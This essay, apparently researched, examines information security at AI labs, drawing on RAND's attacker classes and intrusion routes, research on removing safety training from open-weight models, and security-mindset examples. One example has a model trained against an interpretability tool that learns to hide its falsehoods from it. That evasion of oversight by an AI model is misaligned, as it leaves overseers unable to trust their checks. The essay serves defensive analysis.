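# Information security at AI labs and the long-term future: what a breach could change

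## What does an AI lab have to protect?

AI labs are the companies and institutes that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Information security at these labs means keeping their files, machines and know-how away from people who have no right to them, and keeping all of it in working order. Banks and hospitals do the same kind of work, but a lab's most valuable possession is a file containing a trained model. Making that file can take hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, and anyone who gets full access to it can copy it in an afternoon. Since about 2019 the subject has also drawn people concerned with the long-term future of humanity, who think that a theft from a lab could affect how safely the world develops advanced AI.

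### The weights

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of fragments, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The computer calculates these probabilities by multiplying and adding, using billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called the model's weights. The structure of the calculation (how many layers it has and how they connect) is the architecture, which engineers choose before training begins.

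Training sets the weights automatically, starting from numbers that are close to random. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the token that came next. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have given a better prediction, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights encode grammar, facts and considerable programming skill. Further training, for example on people's ratings of answers, turns this raw predictor into a usable assistant. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. The computer loads them, passes the user's text through them and produces the reply one token at a time.

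Making the weights and using them therefore require very different things. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a lab needs a great deal of computing power and training data, along with good methods, to make them. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 would have taken a single processor thousands of years and reportedly cost $78 million; Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Someone who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

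Training has become more expensive since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the cost of the most expensive training run to date at roughly ten times that of GPT-4's. The final run is also the smaller part of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax spent far less than OpenAI on research computing, and final runs took about 12% of that budget at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

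Each answer from a model costs little to produce, but a lab with millions of users still spends a lot on serving them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. A thief who wants the model for private use has no customers to serve and avoids nearly all of both costs.

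The file itself is tiny compared with these sums. Amazon has published the weights of a model named Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 2.2 terabytes. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists a download of 2.22 terabytes, along with versions of 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes that store each number less precisely. A large portable drive can hold any of them. Over a one-gigabit connection, which many homes now have, the smallest version takes under an hour and a half to copy and the largest about five hours. Amazon trained Ergo on large clusters of processors, but four of Nvidia's GB300 chips are enough to run the smallest version and sixteen processors are enough for the largest, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

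The size of a model's file helps the defender a little. A few terabytes are harder to sneak out of a building than a password of a few characters, and RAND counted the size of the most capable models as a reason why a lab can hope to notice or block an unauthorised copy.

A lab may not notice that its model's weights have been stolen, because the thief takes a copy while the originals stay on the lab's servers and the model keeps answering customers as before. Security engineers call this kind of unauthorized copying of data out of a system exfiltration. A lab finds out when its monitoring has recorded the transfer or when the copy turns up somewhere else, and by then it has no way to recall the copy. Films and commercial software are also expensive to make and easy to copy, but their owners usually have to give customers a copy to earn money, whereas a lab can sell the use of a model for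 years without releasing the weights.

### What else a lab holds

Those billions spent on experiments buy, in large part, knowledge of which ideas work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. Some concern how the basic model is built and trained. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was one of these before its inventors published it, and a new way of cleaning training data at scale would be another. Other insights, such as the technique of steering a model with human ratings, improve it after its basic training. A third group makes a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. One example is storing the weights less precisely, as Amazon did with the smaller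 versions of Ergo. The definition excludes the weights, the raw data and anything that is already common knowledge in the field.

These methods account for a large part of AI's progress. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Better methods alone therefore produced a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

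A lab cannot lock an insight away in a single file, because the same training recipe may be in source code, a design document, a chat between colleagues and the memories of the people who developed it. Some recipes run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which gives them some natural protection. Others fit into a few sentences and can be just as important. Experts at a workshop that RAND held in 2025 thought that an idea as consequential as the one at the heart of the transformer could leak through casual conversation at a party. Someone who obtains a model's weights can use that model immediately, whereas an insight helps them build the next several models, provided that they have the chips and engineers to act on it.

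Training data is less exclusive, because labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A rival can assemble something similar without stealing anything. The cleaned and filtered version is harder to obtain, as is the data that labs generate with their own models.

Computing power is a different kind of asset because nobody can copy a chip over a network. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's success depends on its access to computing power. Tom's Hardware put the total for the contracts named in the same filing at roughly $800 billion, yet the company still says customer demand exceeds its capacity. An intruder who gained control of a lab's machines could use some of that scarce capacity or shut it down.

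A lab also has to protect its plans and test results. Before releasing a model, a lab tests what it can do, including what harm it could help someone do. The results show how far the lab has got and which lines of research worked. A rival could benefit from such a document even if it contained no code. Denain and Wu say that a lagging company can save on experiments just by learning that something is possible and concentrating on it.

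### Closed and open-weight models

Most of what the leading American labs sell is closed. The lab keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it requests and receive answers. More than one company may still have to protect the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, its technology partner.

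The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Moonshot did so in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which was then the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The full download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. RAND excluded open-weight models from its study because securing particular copies of a public model is pointless. Developers of these models can still keep their training data and code secret, as well as their next model until its release, although a skilled reader can recover some of a developer's methods from the published weights.

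Open-weight models are behind closed ones, at least in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A developer's lead is the amount of time its best model is ahead of another developer's, and much of the debate about theft is about how many months of lead a stolen file or method would eliminate.

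Others can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation requires a great many questions but no access to the weights, so security against break-ins does not prevent it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with the model for distillation. Denain and Wu mention this figure as one possible reason why MiniMax could spend less of its budget on experiments, but they draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

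### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The usual definition of information security, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Its three aims are confidentiality, integrity, and availability.

NIST defines confidentiality as preserving the authorised limits on who may see information. A lab loses it when someone copies its weights. That person may be a state attacker, meaning someone in an intelligence service or military unit or a hacker working for a state, or an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access or is tricked or pressured into helping. One of Meta's language models leaked onto the internet in 2023, and RAND described the loss of such a model as irreversible.

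Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Suppose an intruder alters part of the training data so that the finished model behaves normally except on one subject, where it gives the answers the intruder wants. The lab still has every file and no rival has gained a copy, but the model is not the one the lab meant to build, and its customers cannot easily tell.

Availability means that the people entitled to use information can get it reliably and on time. In a 2022 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nova DasSarma, then responsible for security at Anthropic, gave ransomware as an example of a threat to availability, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand money to restore it. This had recently happened to an oil pipeline company on the American East Coast. At a lab, the same attack could stop a training run or cut customers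 off from the model.

The aims can conflict. A model on a disconnected machine in a locked room would be hard to steal, but customers couldn't use it. RAND pointed out that commercial models have to be online almost all the time, which limits how far a lab can isolate the weights. Confidentiality has received most of the attention so far. Both RAND reports mainly cover it, and mention tampering and outages as separate problems.

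### How the subject arose

The idea that computer security might matter for the long-term effects of AI entered wider discussion through a June 2019 post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. They proposed information security as a career for people who want to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. They guessed that there was then room for three to fifteen such specialists, most of them in AI. Their own search for one, begun in February 2018, had failed.

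Two texts from 2022 treated security as part of developing AI safely. Ladish and Heim wrote *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* as an explicit sequel to the 2019 post. They went through the many parts of an AI system that an attacker could target, and added the labs' suppliers and even AI policy researchers to the list of likely victims. In the other text, an interview, DasSarma spoke as someone doing the job and described the weights as something that might be "a couple of gigabytes" in size and cost millions to produce. Four years later, both figures look far too low, the first by a factor of several hundred.

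RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common vocabulary by sorting attackers into five classes and defining a level of protection to match each. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. The report focused on model weights partly because they combine everything expensive about a model, and partly because they looked easier to defend than the architecture, which many engineers have to know and any of them could memorize. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the same scheme to the harder problem of protecting algorithmic insights.

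## Why is security said to be a condition of safe AI development?

The people who first argued for better security at AI labs were not mainly worried about the labs' profits. Ladish and Heim had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They considered it the technology most likely to cause human extinction, ahead of biotechnology, and thought that reaching it safely would take "extraordinary" effort on information security. Set out as premises, the argument that they and later writers have made runs roughly like this:

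1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if its developers build it carelessly.
2. Building it carefully takes time.
3. Less careful actors want the same systems.
4. A copy of the weights gives such an actor the system without the developer's restraints, and shortens the time available for care.

If all four premises are true, a lab that cannot prevent theft of its weights cannot make advanced AI safe through its own precautions alone, because a thief can use the model without them. The evidence is stronger for some of the premises than for others.

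### The danger, and the time it takes to deal with it

Ladish and Heim largely assumed the danger. They noted that experts disagree a good deal about how to reach AGI responsibly, but tend to agree that anyone who tries should develop, test and release it with extreme caution. Much of the worry is about alignment, or getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If a system more capable than people pursued other goals, its developers might not get a second attempt.

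A reader who finds that far-fetched can still accept the first premise, because people could use a perfectly obedient system to do great harm. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this point in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that some people worry about misaligned AI, others about people using AI to develop weapons, and a few about more esoteric problems, but none of them should want just anyone to be able to steal a system and retrain it.

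In computer security, the danger of misuse is already concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Instead of releasing it to everyone, Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while attackers still had nothing comparable. This kind of care takes time, because each flaw has to be found and then fixed.

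The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on tests of hacking skill. The best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone may have today's best hacking abilities without today's safeguards.

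A few months are clearly useful for defending against a model's misuse, but it is harder to say whether they would be enough to align a much more capable system, because nobody knows how much research that requires. Rob Wiblin, who conducted many of the interviews for 80,000 Hours, said that biological laboratories can consult studies of dangerous germs that already exist, whereas AI developers have to work out safety measures for systems while they are still building them. Nick Joseph of Anthropic concluded that labs should practise early. He was fairly sure that the company's Claude 3 model posed no catastrophic danger, but Anthropic still put it through a full set of safety procedures because mistakes would do little harm at that stage.

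### Who else wants the systems

Developers differ in how much care they take. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. In August 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, in Axios, described some American labs as slowing releases over security risks while Chinese labs pressed ahead and trained open-weight models specifically for cyber tasks.

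These are differences of degree. Axios also reported that Z.ai was at first giving its next model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners in controlled environments, a precaution much like the one Anthropic took with Mythos Preview. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also only one of several kinds of care. A developer could train its model to refuse all of them and still know very little about the model's goals.

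Ladish and Heim expected governments to be interested in AI labs' systems because AI might bring military advantages and because industrial espionage pays. They thought governments' beliefs about AGI would matter more than the facts. A government might try to steal AGI because it wrongly believes AGI will decide the balance of power, or leave the labs alone because it underestimates AGI. Ladish and Heim compared this to the early years of nuclear weapons, when states feared that a rival would build them first.

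A lab that sells access to its model can refuse a customer, but it has no say in who ends up with its weights if they are stolen. The premise can therefore hold even if some thieves are as cautious as the labs they rob.

### What a thief can undo

Labs restrain their closed models in two main ways. They put safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, staff who look for signs of misuse, and bans on offending accounts. They also train the model to decline harmful requests, which builds that restraint into the weights.

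Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the safeguards that the lab runs outside them. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told 80,000 Hours that a lab's monitoring is irrelevant to someone who runs the model on other machines. The thief does get the restraints built into the weights, so the fourth premise depends on how well those restraints withstand attempts to remove them.

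Researchers have studied this closely, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in the same position as a thief with a stolen one. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Companies often do this for harmless reasons, such as making a model better at legal documents. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse requests, sometimes without anyone intending it.

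The broadest comparison is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences added by other researchers. An attempt counted as successful only if the altered model complied with harmful requests and kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. The second condition excludes crude tampering that makes a model agree to everything but leaves it too damaged to be useful. Each model, including the five with special defences, was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering, and in the worst case its altered version reached about three quarters or more of the maximum score for harmful compliance.

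The 21 models were small, with at most eight billion weights each, less than a hundredth of the number in Amazon's Ergo. In Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, a far more capable model, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in between two thirds and all of their attempts, and that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese article about the study, the top of that range came from a version whose refusals Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The alteration cost a few thousand dollars in computing, less than a ten-thousandth of the reported computing cost of GPT-4. Afterwards the model refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as before on science questions and lost at most a few per cent on some of the hacking tests.

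Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial reason to publish an unflattering result, but government testers with no such interest agree on the main point. NIST (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust. AISI called refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

Removing the safeguards from older or smaller models takes very little money or skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a Financial Times test in which reporters removed them from a Meta model in under ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The software's author said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)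 notes that many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated wrongdoers, who presumably include anyone who has just broken into an AI lab.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which leaves defenders hoping to make the work burdensome. Inventors of new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred. Even a model that really resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost tens of dollars to break.

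The more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. A thief would then have to teach the model that knowledge from scratch. In experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Other researchers tried filtering on an open-weight model from OpenAI and found it ineffective. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but to work poorly for general tendencies such as politeness or a readiness to refuse. Even a model that knows nothing about a subject can answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook.

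Filtering may not be an option for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A lab that wants trusted defenders to find 10,000 vulnerabilities has to build a model that can find them, and the model file then contains that ability. This is why Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs says "you can't be safe if you're not secure" in a talk with Nevo. Lahav and Nevo argue in *The AI Security Landscape* that even if researchers solved alignment, a successful hacker could strip out much of the solution.

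The evidence for this half of the fourth premise is strong, but the other half, about time, is more of a forecast. A thief gets a model sooner by skipping the training run, and Ladish and Heim expected the prospect of theft to put more pressure on everyone to hurry. How states would respond depends more on their rivalry than on the technology.

### If security cannot be perfect

Karnofsky came to information security by imagining ways the development of AI might go well. He told 80,000 Hours that almost all of them required that "no evil person steals the AI weights". He had earlier listed four things that could improve the odds: alignment research, standards with monitoring to enforce them, a careful and successful lab, and information security. A theft could undo much of the work on the other three. He found it hard to imagine feeling good about the outcome if any state could easily take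 a system and retrain it as it liked.

A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay objected that very little of the research that advances the field spreads through spying. Researchers mostly learn from one another by publishing and changing jobs, the commenter argued, so stopping spies would hardly slow anyone down. The commenter later added that labs should obviously not let misaligned AIs leak. That concession undercuts much of the objection, because the argument for security is largely about finished models, which a rival can get whole only if someone publishes or takes them.

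GLM-5.3 makes the objection stronger than it was in 2022. ITmedia reported that on one test of attacking known flaws, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues had expected such abilities to spread simply from the pace of AI progress. When rivals can catch up in five months by their own work, guarding the weights delays them by at most about five months. The delay still helps if the developer or the world's defenders have a use for the time, but the benefit is smaller than the phrase "condition of safe development" suggests.

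In the 2022 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Nova DasSarma whether labs should train dangerous models at all if they cannot protect them. She said the difficulty of securing such models was one reason not to train them. But because very capable models are alluring and people tend to build them anyway, she thought it worth developing tools that detect an attack under way and keep the model contained for longer. She also recommended assuming that a bad actor will eventually get whatever a lab makes, since a developer who expects this will think harder about which abilities to create.

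When Wiblin suggested that not training was the only safe choice, Karnofsky replied that this wasn't much of a plan unless everyone in the world agreed to it forever. Wiblin also asked whether labs should move their training inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. Karnofsky said that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can too, but that it would take a lot of effort and many good security people to find out what the NSA does and copy it. He thought that governments should set minimum security requirements for the most advanced models, and that there was an argument for treating all AI models as top-secret information.

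A single lab can still decide on its own not to train a particular model until it can guard it. Joseph accepted in his interview with 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's own policy might one day lead it to do this. Wiblin pointed out that less careful companies would probably carry on, leaving the careful one to choose, after some months or years, between taking the risk and becoming irrelevant. Joseph hoped that by then the danger would be plain enough to make a convincing case for a general pause. Such a pause would depend on governments and competitors, and no lab can bring it about through better security.

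Wiblin's last objection was that security work could give false comfort. Even if the greatest security effort in history raised the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, a large state could easily pay it, and everyone else would feel safer than they were. Karnofsky doubted that people would become complacent. He thought that if many excellent specialists examined a lab and all reported that it was unsafe, people would probably feel less secure than they do now, when hardly anyone knows how hard a theft would be.

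Karnofsky also rejected the idea that a state with the resources to steal a model will almost certainly do so. Very difficult operations sometimes fail, and a state that fails several times loses months in which the developer may have built a better model. The state also risks getting caught, since a lab's security has to be much worse for a theft to go unnoticed than for it to succeed. He suggested that if countries one day enforce rules against building dangerous AI systems, they could also punish the theft of one, as severely as they liked.

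These replies to Wiblin seem right, but each depends on something outside the lab's control. Months of delay help if the developer uses them well. The risk of detection deters a state only if somebody is willing to punish it, and Karnofsky described such enforcement as part of a future he hoped for. Delay also helps less against some dangers. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that his greatest concern was someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, and in that case it hardly helps that the lab has a better model a few months later. Against such misuse, delay helps mainly when people use the time to fix whatever the model could attack.

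### Necessary is not the same as enough

Lahav's slogan means that safety requires security, not that security guarantees safety. A lab with perfect security could still build a misaligned model, or sell a well-behaved one to the wrong people. Good security doesn't make developers careful, and it protects careless ones from theft as well as it protects careful ones. A lab's security also has no effect on a competitor who builds a similar model and publishes it, as Z.ai did.

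"Necessary" is also a little too strong. Losing a model that could do no serious harm would be a commercial matter, and a theft would matter less if filtering or some later method produced restraints that a thief could not easily remove. Karnofsky allowed for such exceptions when he spoke of "almost" no good future without security and insisted that security is a matter of degree. The evidence so far supports this more moderate claim, since the safeguards on a model with dangerous abilities protect the world for about as long as the lab keeps the weights from being stolen.

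Part of the claim's appeal is that few people object to it. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested to Tantum Collins, an AI policy specialist, that strong security looks good both to people who worry about hostile states and to people who worry about extinction, and Collins agreed. Some readers of Ladish and Heim, however, objected that security is expensive and slows down the labs that adopt it.

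### The security mindset

Ladish and Heim also thought that alignment researchers should learn to think the way security specialists do, even when working on a model that nobody will ever try to steal. Having this security mindset means asking how to make something fail, rather than how to make it work as an engineer normally would, and looking for weaknesses in the design even when there is no obvious way to exploit them. They took the idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*.

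Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has worked with cryptographers on screening orders for synthetic DNA, told 80,000 Hours that cryptographers assume their adversary is smarter and richer than they are. They also assume that the adversary works in the future with technology they can't imagine, and has had plenty of time to study their defences. After years of working with them, Esvelt rated his own security mindset as that of a three-year-old. In his experience, biologists are often still debating whether to have any defence.

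Ladish and Heim gave two examples of AI researchers failing to think this way. In one, a team suspects that its code-writing model might be a security threat, puts it in a standard software container meant to separate programs from each other, and considers the problem solved. The team hasn't asked how a capable program would try to get out. DasSarma made a related complaint to 80,000 Hours in 2022. She said that the usual environment for testing model-written code had rather poor isolation, and that nobody should let an immature model run arbitrary code with network access.

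In the other, subtler example, researchers use a tool that reads some of a model's internal workings and find that the model often states things it internally represents as false. They then train the model by rewarding it whenever the tool finds no falsehood. The model can earn this reward by becoming honest or by representing falsehoods in a form the tool doesn't detect, and training strengthens either behavior. Because the tool was their means of checking, the researchers can no longer tell which happened.

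Nobody in that story wishes the researchers harm, which answers the objection that an AI model, unlike a burglar, may not be a real opponent. Yudkowsky argues, as quoted by Ladish and Heim, that a powerful search through a very large number of possibilities will find the odd state that the designer overlooked, whether a hostile person or an automatic training process conducts it. The case for the mindset doesn't depend on how far a finished model would itself look for ways around its overseers.

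The research on removing safeguards provides some practical support, because researchers in that field expect adversaries and still underestimated them. The defences that withstood thousands of steps in their inventors' tests withstood only a few hundred in other people's. The inventors had mostly tested them against attacks they had thought of themselves. Casper and colleagues observe that even the methods that simulate attacks during training each prepare the model for only a narrow class of attacks. Hossain and colleagues got their results partly by varying the settings of every attack until they found the most damaging version, as a determined opponent would.

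The security mindset has drawbacks. DasSarma said that the more attackers a system has to withstand, the harder it becomes for people to use it, work together and try things quickly, and that security people joke that the safest system is the one nobody turns on. Alignment researchers would run very few experiments if they treated each one as a contest with a superior mind. Ladish and Heim also admitted that the security mindset is hard to learn and harder to teach. They proposed more contact between the security and AI fields so that more AI researchers learn it.

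## Who would attack a lab, and how could they get in?

If a lab assumed, as cryptographers do, that its opponent was smarter and richer than itself, it would hardly know where to start, because almost any single defence fails against such an opponent. In 2024, RAND made the problem more manageable by sorting attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind them.

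| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
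| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class can also do everything the classes below it can. The budgets cover only the operation itself, and the stronger attackers already have many other resources. An OC3 group owns substantial hacking infrastructure, and a state attacker has legal cover and can intercept communications. RAND therefore warns against judging a lab's safety by the cost of developing the necessary tools. A state that has already paid for a tool can reuse it for much less.

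The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service could attack a lab at the OC4 or OC5 level, depending on how badly its government wants the model. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The public evidence on the scale of this activity is old and patchy. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

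Insiders are hard to place in RAND's scheme because a disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking skill, but already has access that a criminal group would need months to get. RAND put insiders and criminal groups together in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. For most of them, it found real attacks in which the method had worked. It included a few because several experts vouched for them, or because a majority thought the method was new but likely.

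In four of the routes, the attacker exploits software flaws to run their own code on the lab's machines. Some of these flaws are public and have a patch that the victim hasn't installed. In 2017 hackers used one to steal personal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, two months after the patch came out. Others are zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Another four routes use someone's login. An attacker may trick an employee into giving it up, or find a password that has already leaked, as criminals did before the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline.

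An attacker can also target the system that checks logins. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, used it to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials. It may be simpler to bypass that system, for instance by finding a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine.

Some weaknesses are specific to AI. The specialist software for training and running models may have flaws, or someone may have tampered with it at its source. A model may also run harmful code in response to hostile input. Attackers can also use a model's answers to try to reconstruct its weights (extraction) or to train another model (distillation).

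Disconnecting a computer from the internet makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. RAND groups attacks on disconnected computers with wiretaps and side channels, which are the electrical and other signals that equipment gives off as it works. Physical attacks range from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. One of the cheapest such devices is a USB cable, sold openly for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

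Attackers can get into many organisations at once through a shared supplier. In 2020, as many as 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that Russian intelligence had altered. The last category, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, pressuring the whole organisation and getting access with its approval. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired a North Korean software engineer who was using a stolen American identity.

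Most of RAND's analysis assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A lab is much harder to defend if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use the power of the state against it.

### How likely each route is to work

The experts scored each route for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). They gave amateurs a better than 60% chance with none of the 38 routes, and lone professionals with two, attacking unpatched software and deceiving employees. Criminal groups (OC3) passed 60% with 13 routes, ordinary state operations (OC4) with 18, and a state's top-priority operations (OC5) with 29. The routes added at OC3 include bribery, extortion and tampering with suppliers' software. Those added at OC5 include reaching disconnected computers and placing an agent on the staff. The experts gave a military takeover at most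 a 40% chance, even at OC5.

Each figure is the chance that a route would bring an attacker closer to the weights at an imagined average technology company with only basic protection, not the chance of stealing a model. A theft that needs three steps in a row, each with an independent 80% chance, succeeds about half the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Ten independent tries with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

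The scores are also rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed widely. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, physical access and what states can do, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that worry labs most. RAND thought those scores might be too low, because it assumed that states have methods unknown to outsiders. It also marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly: all five in the AI category, password cracking and deceiving employees.

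One point on which the experts did converge was that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve a lot of effort.

### Routes to a lab's methods

People matter even more when attackers want algorithmic insights rather than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes to these insights, most of them carried over from the list for weights. The six new ones are drawing information out of people in conversation, risks from former employees, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside them, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that the finished model reveals secrets.

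The experts in this study rated the human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 study, bribery and extortion scored only 1 for OC1 and OC2. The new ratings are higher partly because an insight, unlike a file of weights, can leak in conversation, and a conference speaker may reveal one even if no attacker has asked. These routes also depend on mistakes by the lab's own people rather than on the attacker's skill, as do exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, which the experts also considered feasible for amateurs.

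Researchers take laptops home, to conferences and on trips, where a lab has little control over who is nearby. A coding assistant with access to most of a lab's code might also leak information by showing an employee material from a project they have no permission to see.

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In the 2026 study, experts answered yes or no on whether each route was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score means that many experts thought the route could work, not that it would work often. The study also had only 20 workshop participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The finding about people is still believable, partly because the known thefts of AI know-how fit it fairly well.

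### What attackers have taken so far

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known theft of a leading closed model's weights. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, describes serious gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against hackers linked to China and other countries, but mentions no theft. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND (2024) counted one clear case, a Meta model in 2023, and one arguable case, a Mistral model in 2024. Both models leaked after their developers had given the files to outsiders.

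Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Fortune (2024) reported no suspected link to a foreign government.

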